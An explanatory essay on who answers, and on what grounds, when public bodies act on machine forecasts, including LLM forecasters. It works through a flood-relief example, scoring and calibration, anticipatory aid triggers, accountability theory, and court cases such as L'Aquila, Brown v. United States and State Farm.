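# Accountability and Legitimacy When Public Decisions Rely on Machine Forecasts

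## What is a machine forecast, and what do accountability and legitimacy ask of it?

A machine forecast is a computer system's prediction of a future event or quantity, usually given as a probability or a range. Governments have long relied on such forecasts to warn of storms, plan roads and set budgets. Systems built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce a new kind of forecast. They research a question and return a probability, often with a written explanation. Whatever kind of forecast a public body acts on, accountability still requires it to answer for what it did, and legitimacy requires that it had the right to decide that way.

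Suppose a ministry in a flood-prone country must decide in June whether to move food, tents and medicine into the river districts before the monsoon peaks. An LLM forecaster puts the chance of a severe flood by September at 30%. "Severe" means a river flow that occurs about one year in five, so the forecast is somewhat above the ordinary risk of 20%. Moving the supplies would cost $4 million and avert $20 million of losses if the flood came. The expected saving is $6 million at a 30% chance of flooding, which justifies the cost, but would be only $3 million at 15%, which would not. The forecaster supplies only the probability. The $20 million figure depends partly on how much hunger and illness in the river districts matter relative to other uses of public money, which is for the ministry to judge.

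If the ministry goes ahead, most likely no severe flood will come and the supplies will sit in warehouses. Aid organisations are familiar with this outcome. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) recounts how the International Rescue Committee spent six months and about $112,000 preparing to pay 1,300 households in Turkana, Kenya, ahead of a drought or flood. The indicator never reached its threshold, so the households received no cash. By contrast, a slow response to warnings contributed to a death toll of nearly 260,000 in Somalia, where forecasters had issued warnings for 11 months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011.

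### Three kinds of machine forecast

Physical and statistical models are the oldest kind. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) couples weather forecasts with a model of how rivers respond to rain. A Bangladesh Red Crescent notice on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, describes a flood plan that calculates the probability of a flood from an ensemble of 51 simulated river flows. If 15 of the 51 cross the danger line, the probability is 29%, and a hydrologist can identify those 15 simulations. Such flood models forecast days or a couple of weeks ahead, so they do little to inform a June decision about September.

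Risk scores estimate something about one person, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or that a benefit claim is fraudulent. Much of the law on algorithms in government grew out of disputes over scores like these. Forecasts about rivers, prices or migration differ in ways that matter for accountability. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 forecasting experts for *Good intentions, unintended consequences*. They point out that such forecasts usually concern aggregates, so the harm from a bad one is spread across many people and no single person has much reason to complain. Forecasts also tend to use less personal data, which may explain why regulators have focused on them less, and much of the work stays inside organisations where outsiders cannot contest it. A defendant refused bail because of a score knows whom the decision hurt, but people in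 a district that went without relief because a forecast came out at 15% may never learn that there was a forecast.

LLM forecasters practise what the research literature calls judgmental forecasting, using news articles, reports and other unstructured material to judge events for which no ready-made model exists. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) illustrates how this differs from statistical forecasting with a property valuation. A statistical model can extrapolate from comparable sales, but it has no natural way to use a news story that a nearby building has begun to tilt. The ministry's question also depends on information of this kind, because stalled embankment repairs and a neighbouring country's plans for its dams affect the flood risk but don't appear in a rainfall dataset.

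Governments could already buy this sort of judgment from people, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Machines are cheaper and now nearly as accurate as the best humans. In the latest contest reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Machine forecasters are also so new that rules made for hydrological models or risk scores often apply to them only by analogy.

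### How an LLM forecaster arrives at 30%

An LLM forecaster is usually a general-purpose model inside a "scaffold", which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as a program that leads the model through a long research process. The designs share an outline but differ in detail. In 2026 the operators of ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, outlined how the benchmark's top-ranked entry, from the company Cassi AI, works. Alur and colleagues give a longer description of their own system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. For the flood, the steps are roughly as follows.

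The system first breaks the question into sub-questions: how often this river has exceeded the threshold, what the seasonal monsoon outlook is, and how full the upstream reservoirs are. For each one, it writes search queries, collects documents, and discards those that are outdated or irrelevant. In the better systems the search is adaptive, so an article reporting a damaged embankment prompts a new query about repairs. Search improves accuracy modestly. On one set of benchmark questions, Alur and colleagues measured an average error (the Brier score, explained below) of 0.123 without search and 0.114 with their best adaptive search.

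Several copies of the model then work through the question independently, and each produces a probability with its reasoning. A single run is unstable because it may miss a key fact or rely on the wrong historical rate, and randomness in an LLM's output occasionally produces an outlier. Suppose five runs on the flood question return 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.54. Their average is 0.36. A plain average is hard to beat, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that 86% of the winning bots in a tournament in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. When Alur and colleagues instead had an LLM read all the runs and pick a final number, accuracy fell because the model gave outliers too much weight. To fix this, they used a supervisor, another LLM agent that looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches for evidence on those points and then settles on a figure. If the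 0.54 rested on an old report of a breached embankment, the supervisor should find the error.

The last step is arithmetic. LLMs tend to hedge towards 0.5, and designers correct for this by pushing probabilities outwards with a formula fitted to past questions, a technique called Platt scaling. In a simple version, a raw probability p becomes

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where an exponent a above 1 moves the result away from 0.5. Suppose the supervisor leaves the flood estimate at 0.36. With a = 1.5 it becomes 0.30, and this is the number that reaches the ministry. None of the five runs produced it. The correction is sound practice, since it improves accuracy on average, but it can decide a case. Had the relief cost $6.5 million instead of $4 million, the move would have been worthwhile at any probability above 32.5%, and the ministry would have gone ahead on the raw figure and held back on the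 corrected one. An official who wants to explain the decision would then have to explain an exponent.

### Scores, calibration and resolution

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. The ministry's forecast of 0.3 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the flood comes and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

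Because the score squares the error, a forecaster does best on average by stating its actual estimate. If the true chance of the flood is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A cautious 0.5 and an overconfident 0.1 both have a worse expected score of 0.25. In any one year, however, a poor forecast can score well by luck, and a flood in August would not show that 30% was wrong.

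A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is necessary for a trustworthy forecaster but far from sufficient. If a flood comes one year in five, a system that forecast a 20% chance every June would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a dangerous year from a safe one. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would settle at 0.16. Another system might forecast 60% in a fifth of years and 10% in the rest, with floods occurring at those rates. It would be equally well calibrated but score 0.12, and a ministry could act on the difference between its high and low forecasts.

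This arithmetic can begin only once the question resolves, meaning that it gets an answer under criteria fixed in advance. "Will there be a severe flood?" cannot resolve cleanly, because people will argue afterwards about what was severe. A better question is whether the flow at a named gauge will exceed a stated number of cubic metres per second before 30 September. The criteria also need a fallback in case the gauge fails. PreventionWeb's *During Nepal floods, decentralized, community-based warning saved lives* (2026) reports that a flood on the Bhotekoshi and Trishuli rivers on 26 August 2026 knocked out the sensors near the border at once. A question tied to one of those gauges would have had no reading to resolve on.

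### Background reading, formal advice or automatic trigger

The ministry can use the same 30% forecast in different ways. It may be background reading, which an official sees alongside news reports and briefings before deciding. It may be formal advice, commissioned and kept on file, which the decision-maker is expected to take into account. Or it may be an automatic trigger, where a rule adopted beforehand ties a particular forecast to a particular action. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, review earlier classifications that similarly distinguish AI that suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgment. They object that the role alone leaves too much out. A system that "suggests" might produce a single score or several paragraphs of argument, and these raise different problems for anyone who has to check them, so both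 the kind of forecast and its role need to be stated.

Forecasts already trigger the release of flood aid. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) describes a UN pilot in Bangladesh for which the UN's emergency fund set aside $5.34 million before the monsoon. The first stage begins when a forecast ten days ahead gives a better than 50% chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge will exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days, a one-in-five-year event. The fund then sends approval letters it signed off in advance, and the agencies begin to prepare. The second stage, which allows full use of the money, begins when a five-day forecast predicts that the water will be 0.85 metres above the official danger level. A Red Crescent team logs the forecasts twice a day. The scheme ran again in July 2024, when 89,560 households received $43 each ahead of the flood,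 according to ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024*.

A trigger mostly moves human judgment to an earlier date, when someone has to choose a threshold, such as the 50% used in Bangladesh. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* lists how often the agencies would act in vain among the questions to settle when choosing one. The agencies could estimate this from the pilot's historical data, in which both stages fired in 40% of cases, the first fired alone in 30%, and the second fired without the first in the rest. Under the Bangladeshi threshold, the ministry's 30% forecast would release no money, although the relief is worth buying on the ministry's own figures. People can also be involved between the forecast and the release of money. The Red Crescent's plan had preapproved triggers too, but a committee still met to agree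 that the forecast satisfied the conditions. All these triggers use hydrological models, and replacing those with an LLM forecaster would be a further step.

In August 2026, Nepal had no such link. The department that forecasts floods may issue warnings but cannot order an evacuation, and no law requires a forecast to lead to one. A 2022 study of an earlier disaster had called for binding procedures to connect the two, but nobody had put them in place. By 3 September the disaster authority had counted 1,252 dead. It is hard to say how many an evacuation trigger would have saved. Near the border everything happened within seven minutes, and the department first heard of the flood when a local official phoned. People downstream had more time, so it matters there who could have ordered them to evacuate.

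### Who must explain what, and to whom

That question is about accountability, a word politicians use broadly as a term of approval. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave it a narrow definition that much later work adopts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which officials show by being open and fair. Officials can have this virtue without having to answer to any forum.

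No single person is clearly the actor in the flood case. The minister signed, an official worded the question, a procurement unit chose the system and a company built it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and LLM forecasters add several more people to it. The software can generate an explanation on request, but it cannot be the actor because the consequences that Bovens lists (fines, disciplinary measures, resignation and public disgrace) do not affect it.

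Bovens counts at least five types of forum: political (parliament, voters, the media), legal, administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional, and social (interest groups and the people affected). They judge by different standards. A parliamentary committee may want to know why relief went to one district and not another, while the audit office examines the $4 million and a court asks whether the ministry stayed within its statutory powers. Hydrologists reviewing the same file might mainly ask why nobody consulted a river model.

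The ministry must explain and justify its own conduct, not the river's behaviour or, strictly, the forecast. That conduct consists of asking this system this question, treating 30% as high enough (or too low) to act on, and spending the money accordingly. Replying that "the forecast was 30%" therefore answers only a fraction of what a forum may ask. The obligation to answer may be formal, as when a committee summons the minister, or informal, as at a press conference after a disaster.

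An LLM forecaster is likely to cause the most trouble at the questioning stage. A committee member might ask why one run produced 0.54 and what happened to that result. If the ministry received only the final figure, its officials cannot answer. Judgment and consequences come afterwards, and they may come from different bodies. For example, an ombudsman can find fault and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

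By this standard, some popular remedies do not provide accountability. If the ministry publishes every forecast on its website, that transparency helps a forum do its work, but no forum has yet examined anything. Consulting the river districts in May about how much risk they will bear may improve the decision, but accountability concerns decisions already made. The two do affect each other, since officials who expect hard questions in October tend to decide more carefully in June.

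### Legitimacy and opacity

Legitimacy needs separate treatment from accountability because a ministry can answer fully for a decision that it should not have made in that way. Procedural legitimacy comes from how the ministry decided: whether it had legal authority, heard those it had to hear and gave reasons that the people affected could understand and contest. Outcome-based legitimacy comes from results, which here means fewer people going hungry after floods, at a reasonable cost over many years. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people regard the decision as rightful, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. A decision can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. If a minister secretly followed the forecaster and saved thousands of lives, the decision would have outcome-based legitimacy but not procedural legitimacy, and the public might approve of it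 until the secret came out. A ministry that followed every rule but filled its warehouses for a flood that never arrived might have little legitimacy beyond the procedural kind. The hardest issue that accurate but opaque forecasters raise is whether good results can ever make up for the fact that nobody can give the reasons for a decision.

"Opaque" covers several conditions. The sociologist Jenna Burrell divided them by source in 2016, and her division remains the useful one. One source is secrecy. Companies guard their prompts, models and data, and even the fairly open report by Alur and colleagues doesn't name the two commercial search services it tested. A contract term or a court order can force disclosure. Another source is lack of skill. The scaling formula above is short and public, but an official without statistical training may be unable to explain what it did to her number. The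 remedy is to train or hire people.

The remaining source of opacity is the model itself. An LLM's output depends on billions of numerical parameters set by training, and no one can yet fully explain from them why a run returned 0.54 and not 0.31. Full disclosure to experts would leave most of this opacity in place. It is a matter of degree, and older systems have some of it too, since thousands of interacting hand-written rules can be more than a person can follow, as Rystrøm and colleagues note. A ministry that cites opacity before a committee should therefore expect to have to say which kind it means, because if the cause is a confidentiality clause, the ministry agreed to it.

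## Who answers when a decision based on a forecast turns out badly?

Suppose the June forecast had been 15%, the ministry had kept its supplies in the capital, and the river had flooded in August. At least five parties would have contributed to that decision. They control different things and can face different sanctions.

| Party | What it controls | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The official who signed | Whether to act on the figure, and what else to consult first | Disciplinary action, criticism from auditors and, in some countries, prosecution |
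| The minister or agency head | The budget, how much risk to accept, whether to use a machine forecaster at all | Parliamentary questions, dismissal, defeat at an election |
| The analyst who framed the question | The gauge, the flow that counts as "severe", the deadline | Internal discipline, though few forums ever learn the analyst's name |
| The vendor | The searches, the number of runs, the method of combining and correcting them | Contract penalties, loss of the contract, a lawsuit if the contract leaves room for one |
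| The developer of the underlying model | Training, updates, when to retire a version | General product and AI law, and lost business; the ministry may have no contract with it |

How easily someone can be blamed for a decision doesn't match how much control they had over it. The official who signed it is the easiest to identify, but she may have had only a number and a page of rationale to go on. The analyst who wrote the forecast question may have influenced the decision more, since a lower threshold for "severe" would have produced a higher probability. The developer can change every later forecast by updating its model, perhaps without knowing that the ministry uses it.

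Courts can avoid the problem by holding the institution responsible, and under US law the agency, not the computer, answers for its decision. But a judgment against a ministry doesn't identify a person. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) propose naming someone in advance to answer for each decision to which a language model contributes. They add that this works only if people keep control of the tool and check its output against original sources. An official can check the reports that a forecaster cites, but the 15% has no original source, so she can only compare it with other forecasts and with the system's track record.

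The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He rejected blaming whoever sits at the top or the organisation as a whole, because both excuse people who could have acted differently. He argued that each official should answer for her own contribution unless she was compelled or was ignorant through no fault of her own. A forum must therefore examine choices made well before the final sign-off. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that a human reviewer at the end of the chain is enough, when others set the objectives and trade-offs earlier. Its main example is an imaginary city platform, which illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The paper usefully distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide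 whose losses matter most. In the flood case, the vendor and the analyst should answer for administrative errors and the minister for political ones.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed, and he called this a responsibility gap. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict a machine whose behaviour depends on its training and experience. An LLM forecaster seems to fit, because nobody wrote a rule that produces a forecast of, say, 15%.

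Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied in 2015 that such a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to assign responsibility for a technology. A legislature could make whoever deploys a forecaster answer for its errors, as the law often makes an animal's owner pay for damage they could not have predicted. It also matters how precisely someone must foresee a harm. The ministry could not have foreseen this particular 15%, but it could have foreseen that the system would sometimes be badly wrong, and could have asked how often. Matthias also had in mind machines that act, whereas a forecaster that only supplies a probability leaves the ministry to decide whether to move the supplies. If everyone took proper care and the forecast was still poor, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same is true when a hydrologist makes an honest mistake.

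Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worried that blame will land on the wrong person. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the firms behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the errors of the operators and pilots over the design of the systems they were struggling with. An official who receives a single figure an hour before a deadline is in a similar position.

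Under Elish's argument, the nearest human can still be at fault, as when an official had time to ask for the separate runs and didn't. But the argument suggests that blaming the person who signs is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse the forecast. Even that may not be enough, given how poorly human reviewers have caught machine errors in experiments.

### Why a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision

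All this assumes that a flood shows someone to be at fault. Often it does not, and the reason is a piece of arithmetic known as the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avert, and p the probability of the event. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability p, an average of pL. It therefore pays to act when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

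The rule has been standard in meteorology for decades. *GenCast* (2023), Google DeepMind's paper on an AI weather model, uses it to estimate what forecasts are worth to different users. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to deciding whether to check an answer that may be faulty. If the chance of a fault is 30%, a check is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. Under the ministry's original figures, $4 million against $20 million, the threshold was 20%.

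Suppose a ministry can spend $2 million on relief that would avert a $50 million loss, so the relief is worth funding only if the chance of the disaster is above 4%. A sound forecast puts that chance at 3%. The expected loss is $1.5 million, which is less than the relief would cost, so the ministry is right not to act. Over 100 such decisions, acting every time would cost $200 million, while never acting would cost about $150 million, because about three of the disasters would happen. Never acting therefore saves about $50 million, but there is a 95% chance that at least one disaster happens. The ministry can expect about three hearings at which someone asks why it lost $50 million rather than spend $2 million, and no hearings about the other 97 or so decisions, where not acting saved $2 million each time.

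The same thing happens on the other side of the threshold, where the ministry should send relief at 5% even though the relief will prove unnecessary 95 times out of 100. Such cases are part of any working system that acts on uncertain forecasts, which is why Thompson and Gibbins (2026) object to the phrase "false alarm" in *Managing basis risks effectively*, a study of disaster funding based on a survey of 28 practitioners and six interviews.

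Thompson and Gibbins distinguish bad luck in a single event from model error, where the probabilities themselves are wrong. If the true risk behind those 3% forecasts were 5%, the ministry should have acted every time. One flood cannot show whether the probabilities were wrong. Even 100 decisions may not be enough, since sound 3% forecasts would still be followed by five or more disasters about 18% of the time. But a forum can ask whether anyone had checked the forecasts, and neglecting to check is a failing whether or not the river floods. Thompson and Gibbins's respondents reported that organisations do not routinely test forecasts on the quantity that matters to the decision, and often choose them for availability and the provider's reputation.

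The rule treats losses as sums that can offset each other, but Thompson and Gibbins point out that savings in one flood do not make up for lives lost in another. A ministry may reasonably set a lower threshold for that reason. It should do so before the forecast arrives, because afterwards it could choose a value for L that justifies whatever decision it prefers.

### Judging outcomes or judging process

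A forum can hold officials to account for results or for how they decided. Judging by results is simple and hard to evade, but knowing the result can distort how people judge the decision. In 1988 experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned that the patient had died. At a June 2026 conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock described how confident people become in explanations they construct after the fact.

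Officials who expect this kind of judgment will protect themselves. If a ministry's staff are punished for missed floods but never for wasted relief, they have reason to act even when the probability of a flood is 1%. In the example above, they would spend $200 million on 100 relief operations to avert a single loss of $50 million. Human experts can also protect themselves by using vague phrases where a machine forecast would record a number. Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility", for example, can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

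Judging decisions by process avoids punishing bad luck and also identifies poor decisions that happened to turn out well. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues illustrate the philosophical idea of moral luck with a drunk driver who gets home safely. A ministry that ignored a 60% forecast in a dry year was lucky in the same way. But process accountability can reward good paperwork. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for results made more accurate forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, though process accountability did help people share what they knew.

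Those forecasters had many questions and frequent scores, so luck had time to even out. For the same reason, a buyer can fairly judge a vendor by results if its system answers thousands of questions. A minister who faces one severe flood in five years is more fairly judged by what she knew, what she asked and whether the threshold was defensible. Professional standards would help, but forecasting has few. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues leave open when forecasting is risky enough to impose a duty of care, and to whom forecasters would owe it.

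### L'Aquila: convicted for reassurance

The most famous prosecution over a forecast arose from a meeting of scientists in L'Aquila, Italy, on 31 March 2009. Tremors had shaken the area since October, and an amateur seismologist was alarming residents with predictions of a large earthquake. As Imperiale and Vanclay recount in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (2019), the head of Italy's civil protection department, Guido Bertolaso, told a regional councillor by phone that the meeting would be "more of a media move" to calm people. He also told her the experts would say that many small shocks were better than silence because they released energy.

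At the hour-long meeting, the scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One of them, Franco Barberi, added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was better building. Local and national media instead broadcast an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had recorded earlier that day. He said that there was no danger, that the scientific community had confirmed the situation was favourable, and that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. Six days later, at 3:32 in the morning, an earthquake killed 309 people.

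The charges in the Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012) judgment were negligent manslaughter and negligent injury, committed in cooperation. Prosecutors did not charge anyone with failing to predict the earthquake. Eos reported that the charges rested on an inadequate risk assessment and on false reassurance, which the prosecution linked to 29 of the deaths. Local people usually left their houses after a tremor, and prosecutors claimed that the reassurance had kept them indoors. In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, sentenced De Bernardinis and six scientists to six years each. He held that the scientists should have considered the weakness of the buildings and corrected any misleading statements the department made to the public.

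Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the defence argued on appeal that nobody had proved the meeting caused residents to act as they did, and that the scientists could not be held responsible for De Bernardinis's statements. In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six. It found that they had given correct scientific advice, that no regulation specified what a proper risk assessment must contain, and that only the department was responsible for informing the public. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, with a two-year sentence that Mackinnon (2014) reported was suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both results a year later.

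The courts thus separated the adviser's duty to use the best available science from the official's duty to tell the public the truth about it. No court has yet applied this distinction to machine forecasts, but doing so would put most of the legal risk on the spokesperson who turns a 15% chance into "no flood expected". Vendors would be less protected than this suggests. Imperiale and Vanclay argue that the scientists were cleared only because Italian rules defined risk assessment so poorly, and a contract or statute that specified what a forecast must cover would remove that defence.

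Proving causation remains a serious obstacle for victims. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that, in a later civil case over the deaths of seven students, an appeal court refused compensation because there was no certain evidence that the reassurances had affected what the students did. The court also ordered their families to pay almost €14,000 in costs. But a missing forecast can also count as a cause, so a ministry cannot assume that it is safer not to ask for one. In February 2026 a court in Perugia sentenced three people over the avalanche that hit the Hotel Rigopiano in 2017. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Rigopiano* quotes the court's reasons, in which it called the absence of a map of likely avalanches a "definite causal factor".

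### *Brown v. United States*: immune for a forecast

American law protects public forecasters far more. On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank after the National Weather Service had predicted good weather. By the time the Weather Service issued a gale warning the next morning, the boats could not turn back. Winds passed 70 knots and waves reached 30 to 40 feet. The *Fairwind* sank, killing three men, and a wave swept a fourth off the *Sea Fever*. A weather buoy on Georges Bank had been giving erratic wind readings since September, and the government had neither repaired nor replaced it.

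According to Weatherwise, the trial court awarded the families $1.25 million because the government had set up a forecasting service that it knew fishermen relied on. The First Circuit reversed the award in *Brown v. United States* (1986). Congress had allowed people to sue the federal government for negligence but kept the government immune for "discretionary" functions, even where officials abuse their discretion. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that leaving the buoy unrepaired was unreasonable, but still found the government immune. They reasoned that people rely on every public service, so the immunity would disappear if reliance alone created a duty of care. Courts would also have to decide how many buoys, computers and staff a good forecast requires, which is a question about budgets.

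The families' best precedent was a 1955 Supreme Court case that held the government to a duty of care when the light failed at a lighthouse that an official list advertised as working. The First Circuit distinguished the two cases because nobody had told the fishermen that the buoy was working. They had relied on a forecast, and the buoy was one of many sources for it. The court said that the government "did not create the weather". It also held that the government did not have to announce that it had stopped using the buoy's wind data, because its policy of not reporting the workings of its forecasting system was itself discretionary.

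Later courts have ruled the same way. The US Department of Justice's *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* brief cites a 2001 decision that protected the Weather Service after it gave no warning of riptides. The law is less settled for physical aids to navigation. A different appeals court held in 1985 that once the Coast Guard marks a hazard with a buoy, it must mark it properly. The First Circuit thought this rule would tempt officials to place no buoy at all.

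*Brown* applies to AI forecasts only by analogy. The agency in that case issued forecasts itself, rather than buying one and acting on it. The ruling also limits only lawsuits for damages, so Congress can still question officials. The lighthouse case may be a more relevant precedent. If an agency tells the public that its LLM forecaster reads live river gauges when the feed has been down since September, it has misstated a fact, as the government did with the lighthouse. In both Italy and the United States, officials seem to face more legal risk from false assurances than from wrong predictions.

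### When the forecast itself releases the money

When a forecast triggers funding automatically, no official approves the release that day, so responsibility lies with those who approved the plan beforehand. In the UN's Bangladesh pilot, the senior UN official in the country and the agencies endorsed the plan on 25 June 2020, and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved it on 26 June. On 4 July the forecast crossed the first threshold, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million. This was the fund's fastest allocation since its creation in 2005, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian office. The plan allowed officials to call a meeting after the trigger, but only to discuss coordination.

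If no flood had followed, the people to question would have been those who set the threshold, not the Red Crescent team that read the forecast. The Centre's analysts had compared both forecasting models with records of floods since 1987 and recommended thresholds, and staff from the UN and the Red Cross had revised the plan accordingly. Many people were still involved, but they left a dated document ending with an approval, which most ministries could not produce for a decision made in a hurry.

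The people who set a trigger are also accountable for what it misses. Thompson and Gibbins describe an insurance scheme that failed to pay out during the 2016 drought in Malawi, partly because its model used inappropriate data on which crops farmers had planted. They suggest graded triggers, which release money for low-cost measures first, and conditions for withdrawing a trigger when the outlook changes. They also advise against building black-box models into critical systems. One practitioner who depended on a commercial model told Thompson and Gibbins that another model might give a different answer, but that he or she "wouldn't know which is more valid".

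Some of these schemes already use AI forecasts. CERF, the UN emergency fund, describes a Nigerian plan that either the European flood model or Google's flood forecast can trigger. CERF released $7 million in September 2025, after government agencies had confirmed the forecasts, according to Anticipation Hub (2025). Both systems predict river flow, and their users can test them against past floods. An LLM forecaster is harder to test this way because its training data may include news reports of those floods. The test results also might no longer hold after the vendor updates the model.

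Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the Harvard conference that she wanted "predictive capability to take me up to the point of decision", with a person exercising judgment and taking responsibility before anyone deploys resources. Taken literally, that rules out the Bangladesh scheme. Its defenders can reply that people exercised judgment earlier, and that a cyclone may leave just two or three days to act. Kayyem's position is strongest where acting on a wrong forecast does harm, as a forced evacuation can, and weaker for a $53 payment to a poor household, which is useful even if the river stays low.

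Some funds leave the decision to people. The Start Fund, which finances aid agencies, relies on a committee of experts. Thompson and Gibbins find this slower and less consistent than an automatic trigger but more adaptable, with accountability coming from rotating membership and open decisions. The committee has released money ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in cross-border displacement in Costa Rica. According to ReliefWeb, the fund also avoids triggers for conflict because it lacks the consistent indicators needed to set a threshold in advance. LLM forecasters have the most to add on outbreaks, displacement and conflict, since no established model covers them well. This favours giving their forecasts to a committee that must answer for its decisions, rather than using them to trigger payments automatically.

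## What must a United States agency explain when it relies on a forecasting model?

*Brown* was a claim for damages. People who object to a federal agency's decision can also ask a court to cancel it, and the agency has less protection against that kind of challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". An agency that bases a rule on a forecast must explain why it believed the forecast and how the forecast led to the rule, though the forecast doesn't have to prove correct. Courts worked out what that explanation must contain in cases about older computer models. No court seems to have reviewed a rule based on an LLM forecaster, so those cases apply only by analogy.

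### State Farm and Chenery

The leading case on arbitrary agency decisions, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a prediction. In 1981 the US highway safety agency cancelled a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. It predicted that most manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could detach, and that many drivers would detach them, so the requirement might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary because the agency had not discussed requiring airbags instead, which would have avoided the problem of detachable belts.

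The Supreme Court has said an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails this test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to count as expert judgment. Judges must not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. Lawyers often call this standard "hard look" review, although *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, describes it as fairly deferential in practice.

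Under an older rule, courts judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during a reorganisation, citing principles it believed courts had established. The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principles, and it refused to consider whether the Commission might have had other good reasons. The Commission later reached the same result based on its own judgement instead of court precedent, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

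*Chenery* matters more now that an LLM can write a plausible defence of almost any rule in seconds. A court should disregard a defence written after somebody sues. It should also disregard a test of the forecaster's accuracy that the agency ran only once litigation had begun, however good the results. The agency could start again, as the securities regulator did, and rely on the new evidence, but it could not use that evidence to defend the original rule.

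### Courts defer to predictions but want to see the model

In the same month as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Commission admitted that nobody could verify this, but the Court upheld the assumption. It said a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

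In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court was similarly tolerant of a prediction supported by little data. The Federal Communications Commission wanted to relax limits on how many media outlets one company could own in a local market, and predicted that this was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. Its data were incomplete, but it had asked the public for better data and received little. The Court unanimously upheld the decision and said that the APA does not generally require agencies to commission their own studies.

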